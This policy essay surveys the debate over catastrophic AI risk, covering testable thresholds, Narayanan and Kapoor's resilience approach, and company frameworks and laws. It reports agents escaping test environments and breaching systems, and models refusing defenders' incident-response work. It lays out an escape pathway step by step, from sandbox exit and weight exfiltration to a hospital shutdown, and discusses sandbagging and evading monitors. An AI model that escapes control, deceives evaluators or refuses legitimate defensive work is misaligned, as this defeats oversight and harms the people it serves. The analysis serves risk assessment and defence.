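Pinker and Alexander come closest to a crux on whether AI systems will keep depending on people. In Robbins's summary, Pinker thinks the machines' need for human-supplied chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply. The passage from *AI 2027* fits Alexander's view, because Consensus-1 has its own factories before it attacks anyone. Observers can watch, years in advance, whether companies and governments let AI systems run factories, mines and power stations without people.

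They are much closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to Robbins, both want regulation and neither wants to ban existing AI, but Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research falls short.

### Claims that nobody can test

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, made the charge of bad science most directly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. He thought people who warn of catastrophe mostly had no answer except that nobody can prove it won't happen.

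Pinker has a related complaint, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that AI doom arguments are a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic partly supports him. If a catastrophe requires six steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Someone who finds every step likely should still find the conclusion unlikely. But a 12% risk of extinction is enormous, and there may be other routes to the same end, so although the calculation counts against near-certainty, it gives little reason to dismiss the risk.

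Andreessen is right that no observation could refute the bare claim that AI will one day kill everyone, because as long as people are alive, it could still come true. Some detailed scenarios have the same defect. The AI in *AI 2027* behaves well until people believe that they have solved alignment, so good behaviour is consistent with both a safe system and a deadly one. Andreessen's confidence that people will keep control of AI has a similar problem, though, because no number of safe years could prove that people will control systems that nobody has built yet.

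Andreessen's question about the danger zone has had a partial answer since 2025. According to Platformer, OpenAI's safety framework sets a "critical" level for hacking, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, AI safety experts said that OpenAI's models had reached it. Any dispute over that judgement would be about evidence for a stated threshold, which is what Andreessen asked for. However, the threshold covers only one dangerous ability and has little bearing on extinction. Extinction from AI may be closer to what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

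### The insiders and their record

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ball objects that nobody asked how Hubinger got the number. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon to describe how extinction might happen, he pointed to the Hugging Face breach, and Ball responded, "That's all you've got?" Ball also argues that most predictions from people in the AI industry have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator.

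He could cite many failed predictions about AI. According to Brookings, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and 2023 passed without it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

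The sceptics' forecasts have been no better. Pinker's doubts of 2022 and 2023 were quickly proved wrong. In July 2025 Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Within a year Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Both sides have predicted dates badly, which is a reason to give little weight to anyone's date, including a sceptic's "not for decades".

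The warnings could serve the industry and still be accurate. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the best reply to the charge that they are a corporate plot. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. If financial interest discredits a view, it also counts against the skepticism of LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

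But Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He objects that sincerity and technical skill do not make someone an expert on how societies collapse. In Ball's later essay, the linguist Emily Bender makes a similar complaint about whom the news treats as an expert. Alexander's survey doesn't answer this objection, because his 1,580 respondents are also specialists in AI. Knowing how to train a model helps in judging what models will soon be able to do, but it helps much less in judging whether a pathogen could kill everyone or whether an army could retake a data centre. A government should ask epidemiologists and soldiers about those questions.

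### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ball wants urgent laws against AI-assisted fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violation and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who warns that claims about extinction may conveniently obscure these harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Marcus thinks talk of extinction has made things worse by enriching the leading companies, because investors give them billions more each time someone says that AI will kill us all. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the AI companies' own fixation on a coming "machine god" was worsening an ordinary security problem.

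Public attention is the easiest part of this to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about each kind of risk.

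Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation. This suggests that worry is not a fixed quantity, where more concern about one risk means less about another. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

That is good evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make ordinary people forget present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, since each participant saw only a few of them once, and it does not cover budgets or legislative time. Even if people can worry about both kinds of harm, committees have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so work on one can displace work on the other. Neither Ball nor Marcus offers measurements of this. A researcher could compare,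 for example, how many hearings and investigators legislatures and regulators devoted to AI fraud and sexual imagery before and after September 2026, when Coxon's resignation filled the news. If those numbers fell while spending on extinction risk rose, the distraction claim would look much stronger.

Alarm about AI catastrophe could also help people worried about present harms. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but suggests that it may strengthen the movement against big technology companies, whose actual conduct he considers bad enough. Pinker has long feared the opposite effect, that warnings of doom make people give up. He relied on a 2013 survey from four English-speaking countries, which is included in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*.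 Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. But the survey cannot show that warnings caused this attitude, because gloomy people may be readier to agree with both statements.

### Two opposite policies

A government that rejects AI catastrophe still has to decide what to do about AI. Ball concludes that legislators should deal with the harms that have already arrived. A Brookings essay from July 2025 similarly argued that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because money was short and general intelligence looked remote. Money is still short, but the essay judged general intelligence remote because of an apparent slowdown in AI progress that has not lasted. The essay also said that protective measures would become necessary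 as AI approached general intelligence, so by its own reasoning they deserve a larger share of attention now than they did then.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argues that people should be free to try out new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with problems if they appear. Andreessen likewise wants AI companies to build as fast as they can.

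Suppose a firm wants to sell an agent that reads hospital letters and books patients' appointments. A legislator who puts present harms first might require the firm to show how often the agent misses an urgent referral before any hospital could use it. Under Thierer's rule, the firm could sell the agent immediately but would have to compensate patients if it harmed them. His approach would probably get useful products to patients sooner, and it would produce evidence from real use that laboratory tests can't match. However, it works only when somebody can detect the harm, trace it to the product and pay for it. A court can award damages for a missed appointment, perhaps even for a death. But if an agent's mistake could cost more than the firm is worth, the threat of a lawsuit deters too little, and an open-weight model may be impossible to withdraw after its release.

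Thierer allows an exception for serious harm, so even he does not rule out acting early. He and advocates of early action disagree largely about what counts as a compelling case and who has to make it.

### A test for a concrete risk

Andreessen's questions can be turned into a test that doesn't presuppose his answer. A risk is concrete if someone can state three things:

1. a pathway from a named cause to a named harm;
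2. steps along it that people can observe or measure before the harm is complete;
3. a result that would count against it.

Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" names a cause and a harm but no pathway between them, and the breach he mentioned to CNN is at most a first step. The only evidence against it would be that people are still alive in 2030, which would come too late to be useful. Even then, he could say that the catastrophe had been possible and we were lucky. The statement fails all three parts. It might still be true, but a government couldn't tell from it what to inspect.

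A narrower scenario extends a worry raised in Platformer. An agent escapes during testing, copies its weights to a computer outside the company, and uses the copy to shut down a hospital network for a week.

| Step | What evaluators can measure | Result that would count against the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves its test environment | How often it gets out of a sealed replica | It never gets out in many attempts |
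| It reaches its own weights | Whether it can open a decoy file on a guarded server | The guards hold |
| It sends the weights outside | How much data leaves before an alarm stops the transfer | The alarm stops every transfer early |
| It runs a copy elsewhere | Whether it can obtain and set up enough hardware in a simulation | It cannot keep a copy running |
| The copy shuts down a hospital network | Whether it can disable a defended replica | It fails, or staff restore service within hours |

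This passes. The first step already happened outside a simulation when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026. That doesn't make the last step likely, and an evaluator who found that the strongest models repeatedly failed at the third step would have good reason to lower the estimate. That result would apply only to the models and defences tested, and only if the evaluator could rule out that a model was deliberately underperforming.

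Passing the test means only that evidence can raise or lower the estimate. The test also helps a company decide where to put its defences. For example, a strict limit on how much data can leave the server that holds the weights would block the third step, and it would work equally well against a human thief.

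## The case for resilience through ordinary policymaking

A limit on outgoing data that stops human thieves is worth having even if no AI agent ever tries to escape. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, have built a policy around defences of this kind. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) and defended it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute published both.

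Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies that transform industry, as electricity did. Factory owners who simply replaced steam engines with electric power gained little. The large gains took about 40 years because they required new factory layouts and worker training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy at a similar pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new tool without reorganising a company. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They exclude military AI from their argument.

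### Speculative risk and the asteroid

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already set, so the true probability was either 0% or 100%, and the 2% reflected what astronomers had yet to measure. Further observations ruled out the impact. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when further research could show it to be zero, as it did here. They put nuclear war in a different class because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

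They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. Their example is the paperclip story that Pinker also mocks, in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources. The story assumes that a system could misread an order that badly and still acquire enormous power. Research on real systems could show whether that assumption holds.

A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that AI risk is closer to nuclear war, because it depends on billions of deployment choices and on what adversaries do. Each side is right about part of the risk. Researchers can find out whether a training method produces models that hide their aims, but not whether some company will later rush to deploy one.

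Uncertainty about a speculative risk is also a good reason to fund research quickly, but a poor reason to ignore the risk until the results come in. Astronomers could wait for better measurements of the asteroid YR4 because they knew the date of the possible impact and because observing an asteroid doesn't change its course. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen, and models can behave differently when they are being tested.

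### Trust in stages and defences outside the model

Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals the paperclips or breaks traffic laws on the way. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations generally adopt technology this way. A system has to prove itself in minor tasks before people trust it with major ones, so one that takes orders too literally should fail early, while its mistakes do little harm.

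A system that behaved well only until it gained power would pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception, and they can add defences outside the model in case these checks miss something.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends most on those outside defences, which they call downstream. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so training it to refuse will block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fraud whoever wrote the message. They would similarly focus defences against biological weapons on screening orders and controlling access to dangerous materials. Many of the same defences would also hinder a misaligned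 agent.

All of this is easier if AI systems never become much more capable than people with AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that test this assumption. They expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both predictions are already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had already passed the median public forecaster and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. For persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4, with personalised arguments, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. It also mentions suicides linked to conversations with AI, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly at a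 chatbot's urging. But the forecasting projection is that models will match the best humans, not outperform them, and changing your mind in a debate does you no harm. The suicides and the assassination attempt involved terrible harm, but they don't show that AI is better than a trained person at talking people into such acts. This evidence therefore refutes neither prediction, though the one about forecasting looks fragile.

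### Four approaches to governing a technology

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a classification from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Applied to the agent that books patients' appointments, the four look like this:

- **Risk analysis:** a regulator estimates how many urgent referrals the agent will miss, and decides whether that is acceptable.
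- **Precaution:** hospitals may not use the agent until the firm has shown that it is safe.
- **Liability:** hospitals may use it immediately, and the firm pays for any harm.
- **Resilience:** the hospital prepares for the agent to fail, perhaps by having staff check urgent referrals every evening and practise booking without it.

Marchant and Stevens think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because regulators can't identify the risks well before people use the technology. Liability does better, but it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products. The advantage of resilience is that a hospital, for example, can prepare for its booking system to fail without knowing why it will. The four approaches can complement one another, so choosing resilience doesn't mean giving up the others.

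### When an intervention is extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation as the main defence because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one company's model weights leak, or a breakthrough makes training cheap, a country that relied on keeping powerful AI scarce has little else to protect it. Scarcity also leads many products to depend on the same few models, so one flaw can expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

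They also doubt that governments could enforce it. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck and expect adversaries to match the best models within months.

Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

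1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare. Requiring a licence for every new model would be much more extreme.

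The second mark fits misuse better than misalignment. A developer isn't directly responsible for fraud that someone commits with its chatbot, but it is directly responsible if its own agents attack another company during a test. A rule about how to run such tests therefore lacks the second mark, and if a legislature passes it in the usual way, it lacks the third as well. By this standard, much of what Amodei and other early-action advocates now want is less extraordinary than it sounds, although a speed limit on AI research would still be precautionary.

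Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a precedent. The US government feared that encryption software would help criminals hide their communications from the police, so it restricted exports, proposed compulsory backdoors, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

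This is a good warning against restricting a tool because criminals might use it. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the controls did on balance, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much commerce they delayed or how much crime they prevented. The government was also able to reverse its mistake, which an advocate of early action would count as a reason to restrict first. But not every such intervention was reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

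### The measures most camps could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They call the first three "no regret" policies, because they should help however AI develops.

| Group | Examples | Expected support |
|---|---|---|
| Broad social resilience | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | All camps |
| Foundations for defence and policy | Research funding, transparency rules, technical experts in government | All camps |
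| Direct defences useful in any future | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | All camps |
| Measures that suit normal technology | Open-weight models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Divided |

Narayanan and Kapoor have some reason to expect agreement on the first three groups, because the critic who rejects most of their worldview grants that their conclusions about resilience can survive the criticism. Expecting agreement from "all camps" is still too hopeful. They wrote in 2026 that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but their list includes transparency rules and compulsory incident reports, which cost companies something. Someone who shares Thierer's preference for permissionless innovation could object to both.

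People disagree about the fourth group of measures because the same measure can make one future safer and another more dangerous. An open-weight model gives a small hospital's security team a tool that no supplier can take away, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can take it away from an attacker either. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is sensible for competition policy, which a government can revise, but not for the release of open-weight models, which it can't reverse.

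Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They consider experts' probability estimates too poorly grounded to settle the matter. But not everyone who lives with the risks has consented to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that an organisation's agents can harm "complete strangers who never agreed to your risk decisions". A principle of reasonable consent would have to protect those strangers as well as the developers.

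### Derek Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised the 2025 essay as one of the best pieces of writing on AI and agreed that AI's effects on jobs had so far looked normal. But he asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. He observed that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets, whereas an AI system that builds better AI systems might gain frightening abilities very quickly.

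According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson considers AI abnormal because it gains abilities that even its developers did not foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that software has been better than people at finding security flaws for years. Programs called fuzzers feed other software unusual inputs until something breaks, on a scale no person can match. Anyone could download them, and defenders gained a great deal because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say how far they would go, including whether they would ban open-weight models or stop researchers from moving abroad.

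It is fair to ask for limits, but fuzzers only partly answer Thompson. Fuzzers find flaws, while OpenAI's agents also carried out a break-in, two months after the essay appeared. A good record with one ability is also weak evidence about abilities that nobody has foreseen. General preparations, such as backups and spare hospital capacity, are a stronger reply than fuzzers because they help against unforeseen dangers.

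### Systems that nobody has deployed

The July breach is harder to reconcile with the argument from gradual trust, because nobody had yet put OpenAI's agents in charge of anything important. Even testing a system can harm outsiders if it is good at hacking and can find a way onto the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the process worked, since the failure came early and OpenAI paused training. That is true of this failure, but a more capable system's first failure might be much worse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that people should expect in complex, tightly connected systems, but such accidents are not necessarily small.

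Two controls that Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend for systems in use can narrow the gap. Least privilege gives a system only the access its task requires, and a circuit breaker automatically stops the system when it crosses a set limit. Developers would need to apply both during testing, before they have any reason to trust an agent.

Companies don't always wait for agents to prove reliable before using them. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reported that agents' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concluded that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people. But he described companies that had rushed to automate and were now running into problems, such as agents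 that delete live data. Such losses may teach companies to be careful, if they can survive their early mistakes.

### Whether resilience can arrive in time

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to be smooth. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and defences took time to catch up. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to have AI-assisted security testing and rewards for people who report flaws, which would take money and planning.

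The US government has so far done little of this. Narayanan and Kapoor blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over years, and note that it had not acted even on transparency and auditing, which the camps agree on. This is the weakest part of their case, because they prefer resilience partly on the grounds that nonproliferation is impractical, yet they admit that the government is bad at getting many agencies to cooperate, which resilience requires.

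Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, they argue that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks. They think a new technology causes a shock because its destructive uses are easier to find than its constructive ones, and that the shock lasts until people learn to handle the destructive uses. The harms in some of their examples, such as social media and junk food, built up over years, so these cases are weak evidence of how fast a hospital could prepare for AI-run attacks. Still, the asymmetry they describe is a reason to doubt that defenders will catch up without help.

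Restrictions can also slow defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI agents to reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, American companies' hosted models declined some of the work, so the responders had to switch to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Platformer reported that the Trump administration had required companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release.

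This is good evidence that defenders need capable AI and that a restriction can hurt the victim of an attack, but it doesn't show that everyone needs access to the weights. Developers could instead approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing does for selected organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such programmes important but insufficient, and a small school district may well never be approved.

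Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that limiting access might help in the short run. A six-month delay would be of little value to a hospital unless it used the time to fix its systems. Delay and resilience are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests, but if companies and governments kept extending the delay, it would become the permanent control that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

### Harm without recovery

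The argument for acting early against irreversible harm also challenges the case for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer it by defining resilience broadly enough to include making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a model. For example, a laboratory that refuses a suspicious order can stop a biological attack before anyone is infected. But when the harm would be irreversible, resilience has to rely entirely on this kind of prevention.

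Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a single company could become so large that its failure would be catastrophic. They imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere. They propose spreading power among more companies so that one failure does less damage. This works when the failure is confined to one system, but not when any of a hundred systems could help someone make a pathogen. Each additional system then adds another chance for a safeguard to fail, and safety depends on the laboratories and public health services downstream.

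### What they have written since July 2026

In the July keynote, Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence. AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at open-ended ones, and some limits lie outside the laboratory, such as medical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. His argument is less reassuring about hacking, where an agent can find out immediately whether an attack has worked.

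On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research organisation, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They also plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, partly as an early warning of recursive self-improvement. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. If later agents pass, that would be evidence of the kind of discontinuity that Narayanan says could overturn his and his co-authors' framework.

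## The case for acting when agreed evidence appears

A test of whether agents can do AI research is a useful warning only if somebody has decided what to do when an agent passes. Developers can decide this in advance by making an if-then commitment. Under the form described in Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that any model with that capability will need, and it delays release if it needs time to build them. The paper presents this as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing AI unnecessarily.

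People who disagree about the future can still accept such a promise. Suppose two chief executives consider promising a halt if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. The halt would cost each of them £1 billion. One puts the chance of that ability appearing within two years at 50%, the other at 1%. The sceptic expects the promise to cost £10 million over those two years, which may be worth paying to end the argument. The worried one gets a safeguard in the situation they fear. They still have to agree that the ability would be dangerous and that the test for it is reliable.

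### From a capability to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in an area generally needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. For cybersecurity, the commitment works like this:

1. **Capability:** the model can find security flaws and exploit them.
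2. **Test:** OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, with the best available tools, because an attacker would try to get the same performance. If it needs more evidence, it can call in human experts or outside evaluators.
3. **Threshold:** the model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when someone gives it only a goal.
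4. **Safeguard:** OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

This was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some development of a model called Astra because its evaluations could not rule out that the model was Critical, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and the Hugging Face breach as two signs of growing risk and described stronger monitoring and security. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. Fried's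 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a broad release would follow soon, but that only selected testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

So a written threshold changed a company's behaviour, at some cost to the company, before anyone had proved that the model had crossed it. That is evidence for the approach. But OpenAI paused only some activities, while the framework requires a halt. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August 2026. The threshold also did not prevent the July breach, which came before OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra.

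### Which risks get a threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow how close a model is to enabling the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the framework's definition of severe.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
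- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The criteria of plausibility and measurability overlap with the test for a concrete risk, and "net new" requires marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. The criteria keep the list short, which helps a company take each item seriously, but they also exclude some risks. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework in 2025 and moved nuclear weapons to a lower "research" category, partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings.

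The framework's research categories also include a system's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, its ability to act for long periods without direction, and its tendency to undermine safeguards. OpenAI considered these categories too immature for firm thresholds. The July breach was largely a failure of this kind, since the agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them. A company could follow the framework carefully and still have no threshold for halting when agents behave in the way that alarmed people most.

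OpenAI went further in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework includes three tiers for loss of control and labels most of this scheme exploratory. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading control. A monitoring record with no incidents would therefore fit the lowest and highest tiers equally well. Evaluators would have to test the monitors, for example by having a model attempt planned evasions and counting how many the monitors catch.

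### What the law calls catastrophic

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or a crime such as assault or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

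New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version also banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments modelled on California's law, which has no such ban. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027. Articles that still quote the figure of 100 describe the earlier bill.

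The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by whether a general-purpose model could significantly affect the European market, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or money, but the act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have high-impact capabilities. A code of practice published in July 2025 names four risks that its signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, and the act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026.

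Companies set their own thresholds much higher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no figure.

| Text | People harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
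| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | No figure | No figure |
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic | No figure | No figure |

An attack that killed 500 people and cost $5 billion would count as catastrophic under California's definition but fall below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Two people who warn of "catastrophic risk" may therefore mean harms that differ a hundredfold in cost.

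The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to override them. But an executive order can't set aside a state law; only Congress or a court can. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still planning to comply with California's law.

A more basic limitation is that the American laws define the size of the harm but let developers decide what triggers action. Neither California nor New York names a capability at which development must stop. The European code comes closer, because signatories must set risk tiers in advance and may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, but they still define the tiers themselves. The laws mostly add a penalty for companies that break their own published promises.

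### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or the company might "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. A doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it and the trend, if it continues, seems likely to speed up progress further.

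Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), whereas doubling the yearly gain would bring only an 18-fold gain.

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The third version added the decision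 and removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. That statement is compatible with the decision, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than any single model.

Acting on expectation is a sensible response to slow evidence, because by the time test results show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is already finished. But expectations are harder to check than results. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and that some of the company's forecasts remain secret. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw unpublished data, found it plausible that Anthropic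 had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. The declaration therefore looks reasonable, but outsiders mostly have to take it on trust.

Anthropic's planned response is much milder than a halt. It plans to log all its critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outside experts review. OpenAI's framework has a less sensitive trigger but a stronger response, at least on paper. One of its Critical triggers for self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, and the consequence is a halt.

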